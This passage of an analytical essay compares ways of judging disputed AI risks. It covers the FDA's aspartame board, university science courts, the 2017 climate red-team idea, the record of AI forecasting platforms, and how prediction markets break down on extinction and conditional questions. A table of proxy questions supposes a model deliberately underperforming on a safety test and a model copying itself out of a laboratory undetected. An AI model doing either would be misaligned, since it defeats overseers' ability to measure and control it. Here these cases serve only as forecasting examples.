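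In July 1981, Arthur Hull Hayes, a pharmacologist who had been commissioner for less than three months, upheld the finding on brain damage and reversed the one on tumours. He thought the board was wrong about the natural tumour rate. The National Cancer Institute had found brain tumours in 2.2% of 368 untreated rats of the same strain, from the same supplier. The combined rate in Searle's untreated groups was about 2%. Some of the studies with much lower rates had probably missed tumours, and in one, researchers had used a microscope only on organs that already looked abnormal. Hayes therefore compared Searle's treated rats with its untreated ones, and saw no effect in the study the board had discounted.

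Hayes also found mistakes in how the board had read the two-year study. The board had merged dose groups without a good reason. It also believed that two treated rats had died of tumours remarkably early, at 8 and 16 weeks of age, but according to the records they died at about 69 and 76 weeks. Another tumour was of a type that usually begins in the embryo, and the rat that had it ate no aspartame until it was four weeks old. When Hayes excluded that tumour, the statistical link with dose disappeared.

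Five members of an internal panel that advised him reviewed the tumour question, and three did not think that Searle had shown aspartame to be safe. The panel agreed that the board had been wrong to merge the groups and wrong about the rats' ages, but all five thought the embryonic tumour belonged in the statistical analysis. Satya Dubey, a statistician on the panel, wrote that the tumour data were so "worrisome" that he could not recommend approval, according to UPI.

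The panel's statisticians thought the studies were too small. They calculated that Searle's experiments had a 90% chance of detecting a 20% increase in the tumour rate but only a 28% chance of detecting a 5% increase. To have a 90% chance of detecting the smaller increase, each dose group would have needed 320 animals of each sex instead of 40. Two colleagues replied that very high doses made up for the small number of animals, because one group of rats had eaten 300 to 400 times the daily limit set for people. This works only if larger doses produce more tumours, which the study was partly meant to find out.

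Part of this disagreement was about how much proof to demand. The law required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Hayes told GAO that if you wait for unanimity, "nothing is ever going to happen". Dubey and his colleagues wanted stronger evidence, and no fact about rats could settle whose standard was reasonable. A statement list would have helped Hayes more than a ruling did. It would have shown that the tumour counts were agreed, that the natural tumour rate was disputed, and that the existing studies could not exclude a small effect. Hayes would then have had to defend how much uncertainty he chose to accept.

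The reversal also looked suspicious to critics. UPI found that more than ten federal officials involved in the review had later taken jobs linked to the industry, including Hayes. GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed him to approve aspartame. The board had done little for people who distrusted the company's research. It refused Turner's request to examine how Searle had carried out its studies, partly because the earlier audits had covered this. A science court on AI would face the same distrust if its evidence came mainly from the companies' own tests.

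### How the findings look now

The FDA keeps a timeline of later reviews, though it approved aspartame and so is hardly a disinterested source. In 2007 it considered new evidence, including a National Cancer Institute study of more than 500,000 people, and saw no reason to change its position. The European Food Safety Authority re-evaluated aspartame in 2013 and judged it safe for the general population. Since 2005, an Italian research foundation has reported cancers in rats given aspartame, but both regulators rejected its results, and the foundation declined to give the FDA data from its second study. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", citing limited evidence about liver cancer. A WHO expert committee on food additives left the recommended daily limit unchanged that year.

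The board's finding on brain damage has therefore held up well, and later evidence supports Hayes on brain tumours. But the board had said that the data were not good enough to rule out tumours in people, without claiming that aspartame causes them. The statisticians' calculation supports that position for small effects. The board's suggestion that the rat data pointed towards a risk now looks weak, because it rested partly on the merged groups and the wrong ages.

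GAO interviewed two board members in 1986. Nauta accepted that the board had made a mistake about the ages and saw no argument for withdrawing approval. He still thought the board's decision had been right, because more proof would have been "more comforting". The other member thought Searle had answered the board's questions adequately.

An exchange of factual statements should catch mistakes like the wrong ages. Searle and the Bureau of Foods objected to them only after reading the board's decision. Under the task force's procedure, both sides would have seen such claims in writing before the hearing and could have checked them against the records.

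Jasanoff thinks the board located scientific disagreements well but was weak at producing a basis for policy, because it separated the science too sharply from the decision. She prefers the way the FDA handled sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. An expert panel reviewed the evidence and drafted a report recommending warning labels. It then held a public meeting with consumer groups, scientists and the food industry, where it instead recommended banning sulfites in some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA followed this advice and met no serious opposition.

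This is good evidence that an expert panel can work without opposing advocates, but the comparison is not a fair test of the two procedures. Doctors had already reported people dying after eating sulfites, whereas the case against aspartame depended on 13 rats. The aspartame board was also less separate from policy than Jasanoff suggests, since the FDA had asked it whether to allow the sweetener, and much of the trouble came from its answer.

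The FDA used the procedure once more, in 1983, to consider whether to approve Depo-Provera as a contraceptive. ACUS reviewed both cases in 1985. A study it had commissioned attributed much of the cost and delay to management problems that the FDA could fix. ACUS recommended more staff support, a chair appointed at the start, and a clearer separation of science from policy. It also encouraged other agencies to try similar boards.

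### Mazur's small trials

The university exercises tested less of the procedure. Mazur's exchange of statements about power line fields ended with Marino and Becker's second list. Some of the opposing experts suggested further changes, but Mazur thought he had already shown that the factual questions could be isolated, so he never held a hearing. The exercise doesn't show what happens when the two sides argue in public.

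Kantrowitz held hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth. One subject was whether chemicals leaking from an old waste dump had made residents ill in Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Another was whether the Reagan administration's missile shield could work. The hearings were more like college seminars than trials, except that speakers had to leave policy out. Students, professors and members of the public attended, and Mazur reports that most of them seemed to find the hearings valuable. Nobody measured whether the audience understood the issues better afterwards.

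Mazur based his view that opposing experts disagree on less than they expect on these trials. Some disputes ended when someone reworded a claim to make it less extreme or more specific. This is the most useful result for showing the state of the evidence, but experts who agree to take part may be more willing to compromise than those who don't.

The aspartame case partly supports his other finding, that existing data could not settle the claims left in dispute. Better records, in the form of the National Cancer Institute's figures, did narrow the dispute over the natural tumour rate. But the board could not have determined through argument whether aspartame had a small effect, because nobody had done a large enough study, so its request for more research was itself a useful result.

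Mazur's least encouraging finding was that in every trial, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be prodded. He compared this with the advice that holders of weak patents may do better before an inexperienced judge than before an expert arbitrator, who would see the weakness. The aspartame dispute followed the same pattern. Olney and Turner asked for a hearing after the FDA had approved the sweetener, and on the day the board ruled against aspartame, Searle sued to stop the commissioner from delaying his final decision. Mazur concluded that once these controversies reach public policy, they are mainly political.

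A voluntary science court on AI would probably have the same difficulty. A company that can already release its models has little to gain from defending its safety claims against a hostile expert, so someone would need to give it a reason to attend. Searle had a reason because the objectors had a right to a hearing.

By 1993 Mazur no longer expected governments to adopt science courts. Environmental groups had become professional lobbies that worked with federal agencies, so technical disputes looked more orderly than in the 1970s, though he thought they ended no better. He recommended keeping science courts in universities.

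### The climate red team

The idea returned to national politics in 2017 under another name. That April, Steven Koonin, a physicist who had served in President Obama's Energy Department, proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that the government hold a "red team" exercise on climate science. The term comes from military planning, where a red team attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. A red team of scientists would criticize a major climate assessment, a blue team would reply, and the exchange would continue in public until readers could see where the two sides agreed and differed. Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea that summer and suggested televising the debate.

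Koonin argued that official summaries hid real uncertainties from the public. Many climate scientists replied that the assessments already went through several rounds of critical review. Benjamin Santer, Kerry Emanuel and Naomi Oreskes wrote in the *Washington Post* that June that special teams would give minority opinions standing they had not earned in the scientific literature. Two teams of equal size would also make lopsided evidence look balanced. Lind and colleagues had found this kind of distortion in their experiment with law students.

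Scientists also distrusted the organiser. In March Pruitt had said he did not think carbon dioxide was a primary contributor to global warming, and his agency would have had a large say in who took part and what they discussed. John Holdren, Obama's former science adviser, called the proposed exercise a "kangaroo court".

The task force's procedure was limited to specific factual questions, so it would have excluded a debate on climate science as a whole. A narrower question, such as how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, might have qualified, and both teams could have accepted a long list of claims. But the scientists would still have needed a sponsor they trusted.

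The dispute also complicates Mazur's finding about who wants a hearing. Pruitt's side was winning the policy fight, since President Trump had announced in June that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. But it was losing among climate scientists, where equal time in a public debate would have helped it. The White House chief of staff, John Kelly, stopped the plan at the end of 2017, before anyone had chosen the teams.

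## What markets and forecasting platforms have said about AI, and how accurate they were

Hardly anyone has tried a science court, but people have been betting on AI and forecasting its progress for years. AI companies and outside testers publish new benchmark scores almost every week, so forecasters can keep asking questions that will have a clear answer by a set date. Enough of these questions have now resolved to show which kinds forecasters get right.

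### What people bet on and forecast

A typical AI contract on Kalshi or Polymarket is about a product. Traders bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month, or whether a company will release a particular model by a certain date. These contracts resolve soon and from public information, although some employees know their company's launch dates in advance.

The detailed rules of a leaderboard contract can decide who gets paid. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 took first place on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMArena's standard ranking corrected for the length and formatting of the answers, but Polymarket's contract for that month used the uncorrected ranking, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead. The contract's price was therefore not a direct measure of which company had the best AI.

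Metaculus covers a wider range of topics, because nobody there has to take the other side of a bet. In June 2026 its users were forecasting the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and how many leading AI companies would mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs its 2026 forecasting contest on Metaculus, and the contest includes a question on whether the United States will enact an AI safety statute or executive order that year. Manifold's users write their own questions.

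Few of these questions are about risk. In late October 2026 a Metaculus list included 21 questions related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Most were about dates, economic effects or who would build it. Only one was about whether humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Its 168 forecasters collectively gave a 1% chance. By comparison, about 1,800 people had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive. The list isn't a random sample of the site, but forecasters seem to prefer questions about timing to questions about extinction.

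### The record on resolved questions

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its own record on AI after a critic had called its accuracy on yes-or-no questions "near chance". The average Brier score on those questions was 0.207, slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Metaculus found that its users did better when the answer was a number or a date. It scores those forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a range of possible answers. The average was 0.096, and Metaculus argued that luck was even less likely to explain this result than the yes-or-no one. It also conceded that forecasters with a good record on topics such as access to hardware might still get the date of AGI wrong.

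The crowd's forecasts were much less accurate further from resolution. In scores Metaculus had published earlier, where lower is better, its crowd averaged 0.198 at resolution on 46 AI questions, but 0.254 a year ahead on the 13 questions that had been open that long. On the same 13 questions, a version of the crowd forecast that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.107. Thirteen questions are too few to prove much, but the Good Judgment Project also found that this weighting helped, on a far larger set.

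The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the final forecasts beat a completely uncertain one. The average logarithmic score was 0.701 (higher is better), compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. The forecasters on the AI questions may have been less skilled, or their questions may have been harder.

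The most striking errors come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The tournament mainly tested whether people who disagreed about catastrophic risks could change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

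| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four mistakes share a cause, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and this raised all four results. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

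Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. But many of those questions were about things that change slowly, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate such a formula would be on questions about AI.

A more recent survey was much more accurate. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the website AI Digest, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were junior people with some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

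| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
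| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first two benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, perhaps partly because of flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey had supplied an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

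The same survey included four questions about danger, based on the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do so for model autonomy. Both happened. The median forecast was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework. Questions like these measure risk more directly than benchmark scores do, but the company being assessed decides how they resolve and can remove the categories they depend on.

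This group did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 tournament, partly because its forecasts covered one year instead of several and the organisers gave it recent scores to start from. It was also a self-selected group that expected rapid progress, which is an advantage in a year of rapid progress. But belief in fast progress can't be the whole explanation, because people in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

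### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide a much better record. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, has regularly surveyed the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025 and plans to continue for three years, giving a dated record of how opinion changes. Panel members also explain their answers, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. The paper found that disagreement among experts accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

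An early result suggests that LEAP's experts still underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

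A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The jump from 14% to 33% is therefore about three problems, and the scores exaggerate how much AI as a whole had improved. This is a fair warning about small tests, but the forecast was still wrong, because the result it predicted for 2030 came within weeks.

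The second result concerns METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon for any model was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasters had the size of the increase about right but expected it to take eight months, and it took less than three weeks.

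The same experts gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their two answers. Superforecasters said 2028, which is more consistent with their own short-term forecast.

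### How the wording changes the answer

Small differences in a question can change the answer by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap seems to come from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the extra time needed to put AI to use, but both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

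The best-known AI forecast has a different problem. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) resolves when a single system meets four criteria:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, of the standard needed for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
2. It scores at least 90% on a demanding version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
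3. It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages.
4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play and explores all 24 rooms.

The third criterion is the easiest to check. Its threshold was about 600 out of 800 in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 just missed the second criterion, with a reported 87.5% on WinoGrande, the version that the question suggests. Newer models would probably pass, but someone has to run the test to confirm it.

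Whether an AI system meets the first criterion depends heavily on the judges. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who talked to GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But the Loebner Prize no longer runs, and Metaculus' moderators have read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail. Under a related question on Manifold, *AGI When?*, one commenter thought a "high quality" test meant AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the humans, and interviews lasting hours, and GPT-4.5's result is weak evidence of how it would do on a test like that.

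Montezuma's Revenge may be the most awkward criterion, because a company gains almost nothing by teaching its best model a game from 1984. In November 2025, the 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) nevertheless expected AI to be able to learn it in under 30 minutes by April 2026. Around the same time, 175 Metaculus forecasters expected AI to first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in May 2029. In these small groups' forecasts, the Turing test was the greater obstacle.

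A single system must also meet all four criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three criteria as met and only the Atari game as unmet. But he credited a different model with each of the three. A developer could also satisfy the requirement by training one model on all four tasks without making it more capable at anything else.

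### Why the date kept receding

The table shows the median forecast for weakly general AI on six dates.

| Date of forecast | Median arrival date | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 |

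Between July 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus' median date for the weaker system moved almost 16 months later, even though AI systems improved a great deal. Forecasters may have become more sceptical about AI, which would fit 2025 but not 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows that several prominent forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025. But by spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Metaculus' users also moved their median for the first "general" AI, a harder question that includes robotics, from June 2033 in October 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026, while their date for the weaker system moved later.

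A change in who was forecasting could also have moved the median. The number of forecasters rose only from 1,663 in July 2025 to about 1,800 in October 2026, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few dozen updates can shift the median. The published figures don't show who made those updates.

The table's third column shows that the median stayed about two years away for a year and a half, which suggests another reason. Forecasters may have thought AI was close to meeting the criteria but had no idea when anyone would run the tests and convince the moderators. If the chance of that is the same every month, the expected wait doesn't get shorter as time passes. This explanation best fits the figures up to July 2026, but it is an inference from a handful of dates.

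In three months, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and Metaculus' date for general AI moved about two years earlier, to November 2030. Since both moved together, forecasters had probably changed their minds about AI itself. In late October, forecasters still put a 25% chance on weakly general AI having arrived before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some may have thought that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had confirmed it, while others had probably not updated old forecasts.

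The resolution criteria also affected trading on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. When a user opened the market, Metaculus' median forecast for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. In March 2025, the market's probability was 29%. One trader was betting on no because of the Atari game requirement and the single-system rule. Another wouldn't bet because the market required agreement from "industry experts", whom they considered biased.

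### A more demanding definition

LEAP's definition of AGI is much closer to what most people care about. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition varies even within the same Forecasting Research Institute post, where a footnote describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work.

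The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. People often quote 2050 as the panel's date for AGI, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of agreement by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it happens gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

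Metaculus' date of 2027 and LEAP's date of 2050 don't contradict each other, because an AI could pass a Turing test, an exam and a video game while failing at most jobs. Even an AI that met the definition in Metaculus' harder question could fail at most jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls that definition too strict, because it requires robotics, and too loose, because it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or make scientific discoveries. 80,000 Hours also thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, which could make its dates early whatever the definition.

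LEAP's method of resolving questions has also caused problems. One early question asked panelists to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that this left no option for someone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute also presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, although panelists had forecast what share of the panel would later pick it. Someone who is sure of moderate progress, but thinks a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid while believing its probability is zero. The institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers of the post pointed this out.

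### Which AI questions people forecast well

People have forecast AI best when the answer was a published number due within about a year and they knew the latest figure. They have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, so future scores will probably be somewhat above the median forecast. No such simple correction works outside benchmarks, because forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern, and Prieto's forecasters overestimated growth in computing power. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, where forecasters had much less to extrapolate from.

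Nobody can yet say how accurate the AGI forecasts are because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, too few have resolved to check their calibration. People with good short-term records don't agree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement about AGI, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

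## Risks that a market cannot pay out on, and the proposed remedies

Contracts on AI launch dates and benchmark scores resolve within a year or two. Governments worry more about disasters that may be decades away or that would leave nobody alive to collect a payout. An exchange can list contracts on these disasters too, but their prices are much harder to read as probabilities.

### Long horizons

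Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a disaster that kills at least a million people in the next ten years, and it trades at 10 cents. Hana thinks the chance is only 2%. She can buy a "no" contract for 90 cents and expect to receive 98 cents ten years later, a return of about 0.9% a year. Even if she were certain that no disaster would happen, she would earn just 1.1% a year. If government bonds pay 4% a year, her 90 cents would grow to $1.33 in the same time, so she has no reason to correct the price.

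Someone who buys yes at 10 cents also gives up the interest, and must believe the chance is above 15% to expect a better return than bonds. The price could therefore stay at 10 cents while every trader's estimate was anywhere between 0 and 15%.

An exchange can remove most of this distortion by investing the stakes and passing on the interest, as Kalshi began to do in 2024. At 4% interest, each winning contract would pay $1.48, and Hana's expected return would rise to 4.9% a year. That beats bonds by less than one percentage point, which may not be enough to compensate her for her research or the risk that the exchange fails by 2036. She could sell early if the price fell, but then her profit would depend on other traders coming to agree with her.

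### Extinction

Interest doesn't help with a contract on human extinction, because nobody who bets on yes can ever collect. Even if Ivan believes the chance of extinction is 30%, he should sell yes contracts at any price above zero, because in every future where he can spend money, a yes contract pays nothing and a no contract pays $1. The same is true for every other trader, so the price falls towards zero whatever they believe.

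The standard theory of asset prices leads to the same result. Let M be the value that investors place today on a dollar in some possible future. M is high in futures where people are poor, low where they are rich, and zero where nobody is alive. If an asset pays Y, its price is the average of M × Y over all possible futures. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that futures where M is zero drop out of the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date. An extinction contract pays only in those futures, so it is worth nothing compared with a safe bond, however likely extinction is. M might also be zero if AI made everyone so rich that an extra dollar was useless, and a contract on unlimited abundance would then fail in the same way.

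Forecasting platforms have this problem too. Metaculus can award points on an extinction question only if people survive, so forecasters maximize their expected score by entering the lowest probability the site allows. The 168 people who collectively gave a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI may have reported their true beliefs, but the scoring gave them no incentive to do so.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

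A forecast of a disaster can prompt someone to prevent it. Suppose traders agree that an AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it orders new safeguards. The government has promised to order the safeguards if the price of a contract on the attack rises above 20 cents.

If the price were 40 cents, the government would bring in the safeguards, and the lower risk would make that price far too high, so traders would sell. At 5 cents, the government would leave the grid unprotected and the price would be far too low, so traders would buy. The price would settle at about 20 cents, the government's threshold, with nobody sure whether it would act. Because the price would settle there whether the risk without safeguards were 30% or 60%, an observer would learn the threshold but very little about the danger.

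This also spoils forecasters' records. Someone who forecasts 40%, and so persuades the government to act, will usually get a worse Brier score than someone who forecasts 5% and persuades nobody. An obvious remedy is to ask forecasters how likely an attack is if the government does not act.

### Conditional markets

A conditional market returns everyone's stakes unless a stated condition is met. To assess a policy, an exchange can open one market on the risk of catastrophe if the government adopts it and another on the risk if it doesn't. Comparing the two prices can be misleading, because the government's reasons for adopting the policy also affect them.

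Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk of a survivable catastrophe in any circumstances, but the government is much more likely to order a pause after serious AI incidents. The table shows 1,000 equally likely futures.

| | Futures with a pause | Catastrophes | Futures without a pause | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 160 | 32 (20%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| No serious incidents | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
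| All futures | 200 | 33 (16.5%) | 800 | 54 (6.8%) |

A pause would halve the risk, from 12% if the government never paused to 6% if it always did. Well-informed traders would still price the risk at 16.5 cents if there is a pause and 6.8 cents if there isn't. Both prices are correct, but a legislator who compared them would conclude that a pause more than doubles the risk.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues make this argument about face masks in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). A forecaster who is convinced that mask mandates save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying.

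One remedy is to open separate markets for futures with and without serious incidents. Traders would then price the risk after an incident at 20 cents with a pause and 40 cents without a pause, and the difference would show the pause's true effect. But this method accounts only for reasons for a pause that the organiser thinks of in advance.

Randomising the decision deals with all the reasons at once. If the government chose by tossing a coin, pauses would be equally common with and without incidents, and the two prices would be 6 and 12 cents. Less drastically, the government could announce a 1 in 20 chance that a coin toss will decide, with the markets paying out only if it does. Otherwise, the government would decide as usual and traders would get their money back.

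Randomisation also discourages traders from trying to steer the decision. Suppose the government always chose the option with the lower predicted risk. An opponent of the pause could bid up the price of catastrophe given a pause, and if the government then decided against pausing, the exchange would return the stake, so the manipulation would cost the trader nothing. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the trader might lose the stake. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) lists the need for randomisation as a drawback of decision markets.

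The need to randomise is a serious drawback for a national pause, since a government would have to bind itself to let chance decide whether to stop an industry. Traders would also have little reason to do research for a market that is void 19 times out of 20, unless the sponsor multiplied the stakes to compensate. Randomisation is more realistic for smaller decisions, such as which of a company's customers get a new safeguard first.

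Karger and colleagues suggest rewording the question instead. They ask forecasters for the expected number of deaths as things stand, and then for the number if the government introduced the policy immediately and nothing else changed at first. Forecasters no longer have to think about why a government might act. But nobody can observe both futures, so no ordinary market could pay out on the difference.

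### Proxy questions

The most familiar remedy is to bet on a proxy question, which resolves soon and is meant to provide evidence about a larger risk that can't be settled soon. Traders are paid as usual, but the sponsor has to assume that the answer bears on that risk.

A good proxy is one whose answer would change people's minds. Suppose forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%, and the sponsor is choosing between two questions about 2027:

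| Proxy question | Chance of yes | Risk by 2050 if yes | Risk by 2050 if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will outside testers catch a leading model deliberately underperforming on a safety test? | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Will a model copy itself out of a laboratory and run undetected for a month? | 2% | 50% | 9.2% |

The second event would be far more alarming, but it will almost certainly not happen, and then forecasters will have learned very little. The expected squared change in the forecast is a fair measure of a proxy's value, because it equals the expected improvement in the Brier score of the long-run forecast. It is 0.0084 for the first question and 0.0033 for the second, so the sponsor should pay for the first. (On the second question, "undetected" would also be a nightmare to resolve.)

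The last two columns are the weak point, because their figures are opinions that nobody can score for decades. If all the forecasters share a mistaken theory of how AI becomes dangerous, they will choose proxies that fit the theory and feel better informed with every answer. Companies can also control the measure. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, which left a forecasting question without an answer. A "no" on the first question might also mean only that few testers looked.

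Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They propose having forecasters predict one another's judgements, to measure their skill at judging which questions are informative. They acknowledge that the gains in information might be modest and reach only one to five years ahead, but argue that even this could save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

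### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Someone who expects human extinction can still bet on it if the other side pays up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by 2030.

These terms are fair if the risk of extinction is about 35%, assuming people can otherwise lend money at 2% above inflation. At that rate, $100 becomes $129 by 2030, so the chance of the $200 repayment must be 129/200, or about 65%, for the bet to break even. Caplan should accept if he thinks the risk of extinction is lower than 35%, and Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks it is higher.

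The bet works only if Caplan trusts Yudkowsky to have the money in 2030 and pay it. Collateral would defeat the purpose, because Yudkowsky gains only if he can spend the $100 before the world ends. On a large exchange, the terms would attract people who expected to go bankrupt as much as people who expected the world to end. Even honest pessimists might accept because they need cash and no bank will lend to them as cheaply. So these bets let two people who know each other put money behind their opinions, but are unlikely to produce a price that a stranger could interpret.

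### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

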